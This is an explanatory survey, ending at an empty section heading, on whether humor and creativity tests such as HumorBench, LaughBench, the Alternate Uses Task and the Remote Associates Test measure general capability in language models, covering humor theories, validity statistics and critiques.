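# Humor and creative wit as measures of general AI capability

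## What humor and creativity tests measure, and what would make one valid

Humor and creativity tests are tasks that researchers use to score how well someone understands, judges or writes jokes, or thinks of original ideas. Psychologists designed many of these tasks for people. Researchers now also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because of an old proposal that a machine able to write an original joke and make people laugh with it would show general intelligence. Whether scores on these tests track the general ability of language models is an empirical question, but answering it requires first settling what the tests measure and what "general ability" means for a program.

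### Getting a joke, enjoying it, writing one

The phrase "sense of humor" covers at least three abilities. Humor comprehension is working out what a joke depends on and explaining it. Humor appreciation is judging how funny something is, and researchers score it by how well the judgments agree with human ratings. Humor production is writing new jokes, captions or witty replies. Production is the least studied of the three, according to *The relationship between openness to experience and humor production*.

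A single cartoon can be used to test comprehension, appreciation and production. *The New Yorker* runs a weekly contest in which readers submit captions for a drawing. One drawing shows a man in a suit, with an American flag on his lapel, speaking from a podium in a forest clearing while animals watch. The caption reads, "As a weasel, I need your vote." *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh et al., 2025) uses this cartoon as a sample item from HumorBench, its test of joke explanation. To test comprehension, HumorBench gives the model the caption and a description of the drawing, and asks it to explain the joke in under 200 words. A full answer has to mention that people insult politicians by calling them weasels and that the caption plays on the word's two meanings. An appreciation task would give the model two captions for the same drawing and ask which one readers found funnier. A production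 task would give it only the drawing and ask for a caption.

Someone can fully understand and explain the weasel line and still find it weak. Narad and colleagues therefore separate the objective parts of a joke, such as the double meaning, from the subjective ones, such as whether the line is too mean or too obvious. They argue that earlier benchmarks built on the same contest mixed the two, so a model could lose points for not sharing an audience's taste even when it had understood every joke.

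Studies of people can also confuse different responses to a joke. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (Miczo and Zhao, 2026), a review of 47 articles reporting experiments, separates recognizing a joke from understanding it, appreciating it, and agreeing with what it implies. A rating scale from "not humorous" to "humorous" blurs these responses, because someone who picks the high end may only mean that the message was obviously an attempt at humor. Laughter is also ambiguous, since people laugh to show that they have noticed a joke, and sometimes enjoy one they only half understood. For machines, *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?* (Elson, 2025) distinguishes recognition, understanding and generation. Recognition means labeling a sentence or picture as comical or not, which programs already do fairly well for rule-bound forms such as knock-knock jokes. Recognition is the weakest of the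 three as evidence that a program understands a joke, because it can do much of this labeling from surface cues.

### What happens when someone gets a joke

Whether a joke test has anything to do with intelligence depends on what a listener must do to get the joke. The best-known account is incongruity resolution, the theory that a joke sets up a mismatch and amuses when the listener finds the reading that makes sense of it. The psychologist Jerry Suls gave it a two-stage form in 1972, and Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, laid that model out as steps a computer might follow. In this model, the listener builds up a picture of the story and keeps predicting what comes next. An ending that contradicts those predictions is an incongruity, and the listener then searches for what Suls called a cognitive rule ("a logical proposition, a definition, or a fact of experience")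 that lets the ending follow from the set-up. The listener laughs if they find the rule and is left puzzled if they don't.

In Suls's example, a man named O'Riley is on trial for armed robbery. The jury acquits him, and he asks whether that means he can keep the money. An innocent man would not ask this, so his question conflicts with the verdict. The listener resolves the conflict with a rule learned from experience, that only the robber would have the money.

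On this model, getting a joke is a small problem-solving task. *Cognitive and emotional demands of black humour processing* points out that it also draws on background knowledge held in long-term memory. Intelligence tests reward both. However, Ritchie finds no evidence that listeners predict any particular sentence from O'Riley, or that the humor depends on their doing so. A more serious problem is that people also notice that something does not fit and then find out why when they clear up an ordinary misunderstanding, and most misunderstandings are not funny. Ritchie suspects that the humor in many of Suls's examples comes from reasoning that is nearly sound and yet absurd, as when a woman orders a whole fruit cake and has it cut into four pieces, not eight, because she is on a diet.

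Linguists analyzed the text of the joke instead of the listener. Victor Raskin proposed in 1985 that a joke is a text fully or partly compatible with two opposed scripts. A script is the knowledge that a word or situation calls up, such as everything a competent speaker knows about visiting a doctor. Raskin's account therefore emphasizes the contrast between two readings, and it suits jokes whose set-up is ambiguous from the start. Suls's model doesn't require ambiguity, so it can explain the O'Riley and fruit cake jokes.

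Raskin and Salvatore Attardo later extended script opposition into the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which describes any joke by six "knowledge resources". Miczo and Zhao summarize these resources, and the weasel caption illustrates each one.

| Knowledge resource | What it covers | In the weasel caption |
|---|---|---|
| Script opposition | The two clashing bodies of knowledge | A candidate courting voters as one of their own; a politician admitting to being a sneak |
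| Logical mechanism | The playful reasoning that joins them | "Weasel" names both a woodland animal and a kind of person |
| Situation | What the listener must accept about the joke's world | A campaign stop where the voters are animals |
| Target | The butt of the joke, if it has one | Politicians |
| Narrative strategy | How the text arranges its material | One spoken line under a drawing |
| Language | The exact wording | A stock campaign phrase with one wrong word in it |

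In Suls's terms, the podium and the lapel pin lead a reader to expect an ordinary appeal to shared identity, such as "As a farmer, I need your vote." The word "weasel" breaks that expectation, since the speaker is plainly a man and candidates do not usually insult themselves. Two facts resolve the incongruity. Weasels live in forests, so the claim would make sense as flattery of this crowd, and "weasel" is a common insult for politicians, so the candidate is also confessing to being one. A reader who doesn't know the insult sees a mildly odd cartoon about a man pretending to be an animal. The joke also depends on the exact word, since replacing "weasel" with "stoat," a close relative, would remove the confession.

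Not every theorist accepts the two stages. The folklorist Elliott Oring holds that a listener perceives an "appropriate incongruity," a fitting link between things that do not belong together, in a single step, with no fixed order of noticing and resolving. Metaphors also have fitting links, but for Oring a joke differs because the listener knows the link is spurious. People who laugh at the cartoon, for example, do not conclude that politicians and weasels are related because they share a name.

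The benign-violation theory is a more thorough rival. In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) argue that incongruity is far too broad, because accidentally killing a loved one is incongruous but not funny. They propose three conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for humor: a person must see a situation as a violation, meaning a threat to how the world ought to be, see it as benign, and see it both ways at once. In one experiment, 73 people on a university campus read about a man who either buried his father's ashes or snorted them, while an observer watched for smiles and laughter. Of the participants who could interpret the behavior as both wrong and not wrong, 44% showed amusement, compared with 13% of those who saw it only one way.

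Puns seem hard to explain with a theory based on threats. In Medical Xpress' *People think immoral behavior is funny* (2010), McGraw argues that a pun breaks one convention of language while obeying another, so the sentence still makes sense. The weasel caption fits this account because it is nonsense as a statement about the speaker's species but makes sense as a statement about his character. It also breaks the social norm that candidates do not advertise their dishonesty, but in a drawing, where no real voter suffers.

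For anyone building a test, the two theories differ most in the role they give the audience. McGraw and Warren told students about a church that raffled off a Hummer SUV to its members. The story amused 92% of those who never attended church and 62% of churchgoers, although it disgusted about two thirds of each group. The comparison rests on only 39 people, but it suggests that an answer key for appreciation can be right for one audience and wrong for another. Incongruity resolution, by contrast, makes a joke resemble a puzzle with a solution, so a researcher can mark an explanation right or wrong. Researchers can test comprehension without waiting for theorists to agree, which may never happen. Miczo and Zhao consider the broad form of incongruity theory impossible to falsify, along with the older theories that trace laughter to superiority or to the release of tension.

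### Three tests of creativity

Creativity researchers distinguish divergent thinking, producing many different and unusual answers to an open question, from convergent thinking, finding the one correct answer. The standard test of divergent thinking is the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), in which a person lists as many uses as possible for a common object such as a brick. According to *What Enables Novel Thoughts?*, scorers typically count the uses and judge how original, useful and creative they seem. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), a person names ten nouns as different in meaning as possible, and a program scores how far apart their meanings are. "Cat" and "thimble", for example, are further apart than "cat" and "dog". Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) tried out the DAT on 8,914 people in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*.

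In the Remote Associates Test (RAT), a person sees three words and must find the one word that links them. Given "cream", "skate" and "water", the answer is "ice". Toubia and Berger (2026) used that item in *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity*, and they class the RAT as a convergent test because each item has one right answer. A fixed answer is easy to score, but it may also have appeared in a language model's training data.

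Humor tasks divide in a similar way. Writing a caption for the forest drawing is open-ended, like the AUT, with no limit on the number of good answers. Explaining the existing caption is closer to the RAT, because the reader has to find the one sense of "weasel" that connects a politician to a forest. Good scores on one kind of task may not go with good scores on the other, and results from creativity tests give reason to doubt that they do. Toubia and Berger asked people to invent a health app and had strangers rate the ideas. Across their studies, performance on an unusual-uses test correlated with the ratings at 0.23, and performance on the RAT at 0.00.

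### General capability as a common factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the tests share *g*, or general intelligence, a term that goes back to Charles Spearman. Similarly, a language model that beats another at graduate-level science questions will usually also beat it at programming and reading long documents. A model's general capability means what its scores on many different tasks have in common.

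General capability is usually measured with either a composite index or factor analysis. A composite index, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, averages the results of several benchmarks, sometimes giving some of them more weight. Factor analysis starts from the correlations among all the tests and finds the single underlying score that best accounts for them, called the first factor. This factor accounts for little of the variation among models when the tests are unrelated, and for all of it when every test puts the models in the same order with the same gaps between them. When the tests all relate to the first factor about equally strongly, a plain average gives nearly the same ranking, which is why people often use the two methods interchangeably.

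A common factor summarizes test scores, but it does not prove that a single ability within a model produces them all. Newer models tend to be trained with more computing power and data than older ones, which could improve many unrelated skills at once. The factor also depends on which tests are included, so an index made mostly of mathematics and programming tests will poorly represent a model whose strengths lie in prose.

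### Validity, rank correlation and control

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. A joke-writing test would lack it if models could score well by reciting old jokes. No single number establishes construct validity, so researchers combine several kinds of evidence. One kind is convergent validity, which is agreement between a test and other measures of the same ability. The RAT had poor convergent validity in Toubia and Berger's studies, at least as a measure of how creative strangers find an idea. The unusual-uses test had an advantage in that comparison because strangers had also rated its answers for creativity. A test also needs specificity, which is how well it predicts an outcome after a researcher statistically removes general capability from that outcome.

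An invented example shows the arithmetic. Five models have scores on a general capability index. They also take a joke quiz, in which they explain jokes, and a caption test, in which they write them. Each model then writes a comedy routine, which an audience rates out of 100. The two humor tests should predict the audience rating.

| Model | General index | Joke quiz | Caption test | Audience rating | Rating expected from index | Left over |
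|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 20 | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| B | 30 | 45 | 60 | 52 | 40 | +12 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 35 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 65 | 45 | 48 | 60 | −12 |
| E | 60 | 75 | 80 | 76 | 70 | +6 |

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ (rho), measures how far two columns put the models in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. To compute it, one takes the difference *d* between each model's places in the two orders, squares the differences and adds them up. With *n* models and no ties,

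ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The joke quiz ranks the models A, B, C, D, E from worst to best. The audience's ranking swaps B and D, so each is off by two places and the squared differences add up to 8. That gives ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The caption test's ranking is closer to the audience's, with ρ = 0.9. Neither figure means much by itself with only five models, since random orderings reach 0.6 or higher about one time in six.

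Both tests seem to predict comic success, but the general index does too, also at 0.6, so the tests may only reflect that stronger models do better at everything. To control for the index, one fits the straight line that best predicts the audience rating from it. Here the line is the index plus 10, which gives the "expected" column. Subtracting the expected rating from the actual one leaves the part of each model's comic success that the index does not account for. Model B is funnier than its general capability would suggest, and model D is less funny. The joke quiz has a rank correlation of 0 with these leftovers, while the caption test still has one of 0.6, so only the caption test has specificity in this example.

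Real studies do the same with more models and more variables. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of creativity benchmarks, examined whether models with higher creativity scores also rate other people's creative work more as humans do. Across 74 models covered by the Artificial Analysis index, the Pearson correlation (computed from scores, not ranks) was 0.66. Controlling for the models' results on reasoning and knowledge tests reduced it to 0.34, about half its original size.

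Toubia and Berger tested whether a word task they had devised, in which a person connects two distant words through three others, added anything to older creativity tests. They predicted the rated creativity of each person's app idea from the older tests alone, and then from the older tests and the new task together. In their largest study making this comparison, with 320 people, adding the new task produced a small but real gain, raising the share of variation explained from about 6% to about 9% after adjusting for the extra variable.

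Statistical control removes the influence of general capability only as far as the index captures it, a weakness that matters particularly for models. If the index is noisy or leaves out a broad skill, such as following long instructions, the remaining differences in humor scores will still partly reflect general capability, and the humor test may seem more specific to humor than it is.

For a humor or creativity test to be a valid measure of general capability, stronger models must score higher because they are better at the thinking that a joke demands, not because they have read more old captions or write the long explanations that graders like. The test should also measure something that existing tests don't. The invented joke quiz follows the general index perfectly, so it could replace the index but adds nothing to it. The caption test follows the index less closely, at 0.7, so it can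 add information about comedy that the index lacks.

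## The view that being funny takes general intelligence

Some people think writing a new, funny joke already meets this standard, and meets it better than a mathematics exam does. The plainest recent statement of this view is *LaughBench*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post calls the ability to tell novel jokes that make people laugh "a robust indicator of real general intelligence" and contrasts it with coding.

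The measure is the author's own laughter. Over several months, the author asked language models for new jokes and found none that could get a laugh more often than text does by accident. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable, two of the leading models at the time, occasionally made the author smile, and the author saw in this a "spark of intelligence" that was fainter in earlier models.

The author's main argument is that getting a laugh requires picturing how the listener thinks, foreseeing a wrong conclusion the listener will jump to, and not jumping to it oneself. The author calls this work "IQ-hard". Mathematics and programming tests also reward intelligence, but a model can do well on them with "an incredible memory for past problems" and some low-level recombination. The author adds that professional comedians have well-above-average IQs, but this claim is about people and doesn't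 establish what a machine's jokes reveal about its intelligence.

On this view, writing good stories and inventing competitive businesses are also IQ-hard, but people easily talk themselves into admiring a weak story or a bad business plan. It seems harder to talk oneself into finding a joke funny: "You laugh or you don't." The author wants such a test because once models have enough real intelligence, they may gain dangerous abilities, such as making bioweapons, and may also be able to cure diseases.

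The complaint about memory applies to some tests more than others. The author accepts FrontierMath Open Problems, a set of unsolved research questions, as a partial fit, and unsolved problems have no published answers to remember. The contrast is therefore more between new and familiar problems than between jokes and mathematics. But the tests that companies advertise do favor technical subjects. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), an overview of computational humor, looked at the benchmarks announced with two 2025 models, Kimi K2 and Grok 4. Nine covered science, mathematics, programming or structured reasoning, and only one touched on communication skills.

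### Jokes and faulty reasoning

The link between jokes and mistaken inferences is much older than LaughBench. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, discussed it in an essay about a problem Freud left unsolved. Freud held that jokes get forbidden thoughts past censors in the mind, which fits jokes about sex and aggression but not harmless nonsense. In one of Freud's examples, a man orders a cake, exchanges it for a glass of liqueur, drinks it and starts to leave. He won't pay for the liqueur because he gave the cake for it, and he won't pay for the cake because he didn't eat it.

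Minsky (1980), in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, proposed that the mind censors bad reasoning as well as bad wishes. Common sense relies on rules that usually work but sometimes fail badly. Ten is nearly eleven, and eleven is nearly twelve, but anyone who keeps going will conclude that ten is nearly a hundred. The rule is too useful to throw out, so each person builds up censors that detect when a known mistake is about to happen and block it. In his account, laughter helps train these censors by interrupting the faulty line of thought before the person acts on it and holding the absurdity in attention long enough for a censor to learn.

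This explains why a joke fades with repetition, since the censor has already learned it. It also gives LaughBench's novelty requirement a theoretical basis. Minsky was writing about people, however, and proposed no test for machines. He also thought evolution had tangled together laughter, taboo, faulty reasoning and conciliation, so anyone looking for a single structure underneath humor would find "a vexing lack of unity." That makes it harder to treat humor as a measure of one ability.

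Hurley, Dennett and Adams, in *Inside Jokes* (2011), turned the idea into the evolutionary theory that LaughBench repeats. In their theory, people constantly guess what is coming next from very little information, and some guesses are wrong. Checking them is tedious, so evolution made it pleasant, and that pleasure is mirth. *Hurley-Dennett-Adams* (2012), a blog review that quotes the book at length, reproduces its parable about the old woman who lived in a shoe. She cannot get her children to clean their rooms, so she dresses them in pajamas made of dusting cloth and hides candy under the mess, and by noon the rooms are spotless. Comedians exploit the appetite for mirth. Dennett, a philosopher, told Tufts Now, in *Everyone's a Comedian* (2012), that humor is "chocolate cake for the funny bone", richer than anything nature intended.

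Greengross and Mankoff (2012) list the theory's five conditions in *Inside "Inside Jokes"*, a review of the book. A belief must be active in someone's picture of a situation, it must have slipped in unnoticed, and the person must be taking it as true. The person must then discover that it is false, without strong unpleasant feelings. Tufts Now prints a joke that meets all five conditions. A woman phones her husband, who is out driving, to warn him that a madman is going the wrong way on the highway. "Not just one," he replies, "there are hundreds!" Listeners assume, without being told, that the husband is on the correct side of the road until his answer shows otherwise. This theory requires the listener to have believed something false, whereas incongruity resolution requires only a mismatch that the listener can make sense of.

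### Humor as an "AI-complete" problem

Researchers trying to build joke-writing programs came to a similar view and called humor "AI-complete". Data Skeptic's *Is Humor Truly AI-complete* explains the term by analogy with NP-completeness. A machine that could do one AI-complete task could probably do all the others after a practical amount of tinkering. *Computers Learning Humor Is No Joke* (Winters, 2021) bases the claim on how hard it is to make a joke neither too obvious nor too obscure. The listener must not see the answer at once but must still be able to find it, and judging this takes insight into human memory, language and knowledge of the world. Winters credits the strongest version of the claim to Hurley and colleagues, who hold that real appreciation of humor needs functional equivalents of human senses, expectations and worldviews. A machine without them has to rely on error-prone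 shortcuts.

The analogy with NP-completeness makes the claim that humor is "AI-complete" seem better supported than it is. A problem counts as NP-complete only if someone has proved that every problem in a large class can be translated into it. Nobody has shown how to turn a machine that writes jokes into one that plans a chemistry experiment, so "AI-complete" expresses a judgment about difficulty. Salvatore Attardo, the linguist who helped devise the General Theory of Verbal Humor, made the claim in print in 2001. He retracted it in *How many stochastic parrots does it take to change a lightbulb?* (2025), writing, "It was a guess, let's be honest." In his view, systems that obviously lack general intelligence have proved the guess wrong by handling significant parts of humor.

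Four years earlier, Winters thought the problem was still AI-complete, but Winters and Attardo may disagree less than they appear to. Attardo is talking about parts of humor, while Winters means a machine that could recognize and write every kind. Kim Binsted, who built one of the first joke-writing programs in the 1990s, is also talking about all of humor. She told Digital Trends, in *The funny formula*, that people once wrongly expected a computer that could play chess to be fully intelligent. But she thinks a computer with fluent humor would have to be "genuinely intelligent in other ways as well."

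### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, these sources give the following argument.

1. A joke leads a listener to assume something false and then exposes the mistake.
2. To write a joke, one has to predict what the listener will assume.
3. Predicting what people will assume, on any subject, takes most of the abilities that make up general intelligence.
4. Nothing less than those abilities can keep producing jokes that are both new and funny.
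5. A laugh shows that a joke has worked.
6. Therefore a machine that regularly makes people laugh with new jokes has general intelligence, and the funnier of two machines has more of it.

Premise 1 fits most jokes with a set-up and a punchline. Greengross, an anthropologist, and Mankoff, then the cartoon editor of *The New Yorker*, call the theory excellent for explaining such jokes but find it strained elsewhere. Someone who says "nice weather" in the rain amuses people without fooling anyone, and fans laugh at *Seinfeld* episodes they have seen many times. When the psychologist Robert Provine recorded what students laughed at on a college campus, most of the remarks were as banal as "I'll see you guys later".

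LaughBench asks only for jokes, so it isn't undermined if other humor works differently. A bigger problem is the well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say at once that the ball costs ten cents. When they learn that the answer is five cents, they discover a false belief that they had accepted without noticing, without any real harm to them, but they don't laugh. A joke therefore needs something more than planting a false belief and exposing it, and the missing part may have little to do with intelligence. Kaufman also notes in *Does Evolution Have A Sense of Humor?* that Hurley and colleagues concede that people may long ago have turned humor to other purposes. Even if mirth began as a reward for checking beliefs, the funniest people need not be the best at checking them.

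Two versions of another of Freud's jokes illustrate premise 2. In Freud's version, a man at dinner dips his hands in the mayonnaise and runs them through his hair, then apologizes, saying he thought it was spinach. One of Minsky's readers knew a version with broccoli in place of the mayonnaise. Minsky judged that one funnier, because a person could mistake broccoli for spinach, and the joke moves this plausible mistake to a place where it makes no sense. He suspected that Freud had spoiled the joke in retelling it. To choose the better vegetable, the teller has to know which mistakes people naturally make.

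However, a program can produce a joke without modelling the listener. Binsted and Graeme Ritchie's program JAPE filled in templates for children's riddles. It took a two-word phrase such as "spring cabbage", found a second meaning for the first word, and wrote a question combining a property of that meaning with a property of the second word: "What's green and bounces?" Winters reports that children found the most comprehensible of JAPE's riddles as funny as published ones by human writers. Binsted and Ritchie predicted how a child would hear the word "spring" once, when they designed the template, so JAPE could work without any model of a listener.

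Premise 3 is more plausible for humor as a whole than for single jokes. Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* (2025) describes a patient who answers a colonoscopy reminder with "Ugh, kill me now." An AI assistant has to recognize this as a joke, and a mistake could be serious. The linguist Tristan Miller told Undark that writing a clever punchline is fundamentally different from using humor as people do. Cowie (2023), in *Computational research and the case for taking humor seriously*, concludes from two decades of research that the humor running through daily life is harder for machines to match than self-contained episodes. Asking a model for one joke tests the easier part, so failure would be fairly strong evidence that the model lacks full humor competence, but success would be weak evidence that it has it.

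### Can a machine take a shortcut?

Premise 4 is the part of the argument most open to objection. People may need general intelligence to be funny, but machines may manage it some other way, as they did with chess. Minsky saw the general difficulty in 1980. He thought that running a theory of mind on a computer was the best way to find out whether the theory could produce anything like thought, but that a success could never show by itself that people work the same way.

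Joe Toplyn, a former head writer for David Letterman and Jay Leno, has gone furthest in looking for a shortcut. His program Witscript follows a recipe he used to teach aspiring comedians. It picks two attention-catching phrases from a topic, lists what an audience would associate with each, joins one association from each list in a surprising punchline, and then writes a sentence leading up to it. Given the 25th anniversary of the Blue Man Group, it produced "Welcome to the Bluebilee." Digital Trends reported that this line scored 2.87 on a four-point scale, while Toplyn's own attempt scored 2.80. Toplyn and Amir (2025), in *Can AI Make Us Laugh?*, later found that Witscript's jokes drew as much audience laughter as a professional writer's.

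Defenders of the test can reasonably reply that joke recipes stop being funny with repetition. A program with only one recipe will keep using it, and if Minsky is right, listeners soon learn to recognize that type of joke before the punchline. Anyone who demands new jokes on any subject, and counts only involuntary laughter, should therefore find that each recipe stops working. Some early results fit this. Winters describes a program that wrote jokes of the form "I like my coffee like I like my war: cold." People found 16% of its jokes funny, compared with 33% of human-written jokes in the same form. Toplyn himself told Digital Trends that sophisticated jokes would require the common sense of a typical person.

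The reply works better against recitation than against search. A program can generate lines at random and keep only those that a second program, trained on human ratings, predicts people will like. Winters and colleagues built such a system in 2018, and it amused people about as often as the coffee-joke program while assuming less about what makes a line funny. No part of the system plans a listener's mistake in advance. Comedy writers also discard and revise, a stage that Hurley and colleagues call "postproduction", so it would be odd to disqualify a machine for doing the same. Some jokes also get laughs without being ingenious. Minsky noticed that people tire of nonsense jokes but keep laughing at familiar kinds of sexual joke, and he guessed that the censors for that subject learn slowly. A model could therefore get laughs by repeating those kinds of joke, without being clever.

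Even if premises 1 to 5 are all true, they show only that being funny requires general intelligence, not that funniness measures it. Airline pilots need good eyesight, but the pilot with the sharpest eyes is not necessarily the best. A model can also fail at a task that needs many abilities because it lacks just one. Winters points out that language models read text in chunks called tokens, which hide the exact letters, and that this was a common explanation for GPT-3's trouble with wordplay in 2020. Poor puns from such a model were therefore weak evidence about its reasoning.

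LaughBench has a related problem. If every model scores zero, the scores cannot rank the models. The smiles help a little, and they went to two models that were also near the top on ordinary benchmarks. This is what one would expect if humor tracks general capability, but two models and an uncounted number of smiles cannot establish a correlation. A weak correlation might not trouble the author anyway. Someone who believes that standard benchmarks mostly reward memory has no reason to want a joke test to agree with them, and would rather compare it with other IQ-hard work, such as original research, though the author complains that such work is hard to measure.

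### One person's laughter

LaughBench depends heavily on premise 5, and it relies on the reactions of one person, its author. As the author says, it is a fact whether he or she laughed, but that doesn't establish whether anyone else would find the joke funny. Greengross and Mankoff point out that people reading alone may not laugh even at jokes they find funny, and may laugh out loud at the same jokes in a full comedy club. The author's silence at a screen is therefore weak evidence that a joke failed. The author also knew that a machine had written every joke. Mixing in unfamiliar jokes by professional comedians, with the names removed, would show how often the author laughs at any joke on a screen.

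The comments under the post raise similar doubts. One commenter asked which jokes had produced the smiles, but the author could not remember. The same commenter quoted Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's puns as "decent and seemingly novel". The reply was that a decent joke is different from one that makes a person laugh. The distinction is fair, but it also shows how easily the standard can rise as models improve. Shah and Warwick recall that Alan Turing predicted this kind of argument. He expected people to say that a computer could never have a sense of humor, however good machines became at other things.

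A more damaging comment was that explicit requests for humor make models "try too hard". In this commenter's experience, models are funnier when they slip a witty line into ordinary writing, and one such line had made the commenter laugh out loud. If others find the same, the zero on LaughBench is partly a result of requesting jokes directly. Another commenter replied that people also struggle to be funny on request. Professional comedians do write to order, though, so a defender of the benchmark could count that ability as part of the skill. The first commenter admitted that incidental jokes would be awkward to turn into a benchmark.

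Someone else suggested that models would finally pass once a company trained them on the task with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a method in which a model practices on problems whose answers a program can check. No program can check whether a person laughed, so the company would need a substitute, such as a second model that predicts laughter. The outcome would directly test premise 4. If a model learned to make people laugh this way but got no better at anything else, that would show that a shortcut exists, contrary to the argument.

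## The views that limit or reject humor as a measure

Researchers at Koç and Hacettepe universities in Turkey worked with Mankoff to train a model to choose between competing cartoon captions and explain what makes a caption funny. According to The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026), the model picked the caption that readers preferred about three times in four, while non-experts did so about two times in three. The training may have improved the model's understanding of jokes, or only taught it what one magazine's readers like.

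People who doubt that humor measures general capability would interpret this result in different ways. Some accept explaining a joke as a test of capability, but not writing one. Others think joke writing measures creativity, which they consider separate from general capability. The most skeptical think the scores mostly reflect an audience's taste, practice in a genre, memorized material or how a company trained its model.

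### Only understanding has a right answer

One HumorBench cartoon shows two sharks, one with a person standing on its back. That shark asks, "How about some help carrying the groceries?" Readers can disagree about whether this is funny, but the sharks clearly see the person as food. Narad and colleagues turned facts like this into an answer key. For each cartoon, they wrote one to three "elements", each a single point that any correct explanation must include. They avoided multiple-choice questions because a list of options can give away the punchline.

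They regard finding these elements as reasoning. A reader has to guess how the caption connects to something outside it, check whether the guess makes sense of the whole cartoon, and try again if it doesn't. If that is right, a model that learns to reason better in other subjects should also explain jokes better. Narad and colleagues report this result for models trained to reason only on technical subjects.

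They do not conclude that joke writing is useless as a test, and they hope their work will help to produce funnier systems. But it is useless if a capability test must give the same result whoever marks it. Suppose two models each write a hundred captions, and one audience prefers the first model's while another prefers the second's. The models are the same for both audiences, so a difference in capability cannot explain why the scores changed.

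The answer key is less objective than it looks, however. In another cartoon, a bald man sits contentedly on a giant egg in a living room, and one of two women watching says she doesn't know how to tell him it isn't his. To pass, a model must say that the egg obviously isn't his because humans don't lay eggs. Someone could describe the joke well, as a man deceived about whether he is the father, without mentioning anything so obvious. Whoever wrote the descriptions of the cartoons also had to decide which details of each drawing matter.

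A model can also reach a right answer by the wrong process. Researchers at Cardiff University tested models on sentences that only look like puns. In the university's *Why the long interface?*, Jose Camacho Collados explains that models label sentences of the form "Old X never die, they just X" as funny, especially when they make no sense or have no double meaning. HumorBench cannot catch this mistake because it uses only caption contest finalists and professionally published cartoons. Every item contains a real joke, so the benchmark does not penalize a model that sees jokes everywhere. Adding captions with no joke would fix this, and answers could still be graded as right or wrong.

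### Creativity as an ability of its own

Psychologists have long argued about whether people have one creative ability or many. A good poet, for example, may be a poor engineer. Psychologists also disagree about whether creativity is anything more than intelligence applied to open-ended tasks. Beaty and colleagues hold that in language models a single creative ability underlies humor, stories, figurative language, brainstorming, problem solving and scientific ideas, and that it is "related to but separable from" knowledge and reasoning.

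Their account of the relationship comes from a standard theory of human intelligence, which distinguishes fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, or accumulated knowledge. Creative thinking uses both. The writer of the weasel caption had to know the insult and see that it would work for this speaker in front of this crowd. But many people who have that knowledge and would get the joke at once would never have thought of it. On this view, creativity is whatever makes some people, or models, more likely to come up with a remote idea that fits.

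Beaty and colleagues report two findings against the claim that creativity is just reasoning under another name. Scores on different creative tasks were still correlated after the researchers removed the influence of reasoning. Asking a model to be creative also raised its scores more than switching on its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. They measured reasoning with letter puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet, so a model has to work out the rule and cannot rely on the familiar order.

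If they are right, a joke-writing score should accompany a capability index and cannot replace it. A brilliant mathematician may not be funny, and a model could likewise be excellent at science and poor at jokes. LaughBench implies instead that the poor jokes would be evidence that the science scores exaggerate the model's intelligence.

The prompting experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because its scoring programs rewarded answers that were unusual and varied in meaning, so asking the models to be creative told them what would score well. Higher scores after that request don't show that creativity is a separate mental ability, just as better handwriting marks for students told to write neatly don't show that neatness is one. Beaty and colleagues did check that nearly all the answers remained valid, so the models weren't simply producing nonsense. The two experiments also used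 different groups of models, because users can't switch reasoning on and off in every model.

The tests may also miss transformational creativity, which changes the framework people think in instead of recombining ideas within it. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes around the Sun is a standard example. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of creativity remains hard to assess. Most jokes are recombinations, so this gap matters less for humor than for science.

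### The problem with giving human tests to machines

The more skeptical critics question whether such scores describe an ability at all. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, give the example of the digit span test, in which a person hears a string of numbers and repeats it. The test reveals something about human intelligence because people can hold only a few items in mind at once, which affects how well they think. Working memory doesn't limit a computer in the same way, so a perfect score would be little evidence of its intelligence.

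Schapiro and colleagues suspect that creativity tests can fail in the same way. On the Divergent Association Task, a simple algorithm picks words by how far apart their meanings are and outscores both the average person and the average language model, though few people would call it creative. A language model with a high score might have memorized a list of unrelated words, learned something like this algorithm, or developed a general capacity for connecting distant ideas. Only the general capacity should help it write a good story. Schapiro and colleagues urge caution but don't dismiss every test, and they found that this one predicts the quality of models' creative writing better than competing tests do.

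*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues generally that a psychological test score may mean something else, or nothing, outside the population researchers used to establish its meaning. The paper calls it an "ontological error" to treat a machine's score as strong evidence of a human-like trait. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even for people, nobody has proved that divergent-thinking tests track creativity.

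This argument is strongest against tests borrowed from psychology. It is weaker against HumorBench, which was designed for language models, and against the common creativity factor, which Beaty and colleagues calculated from models' own scores. Benchmarks for machines still need validating, but their designers can do that by comparing models with one another.

### Taste, genre, memory and training

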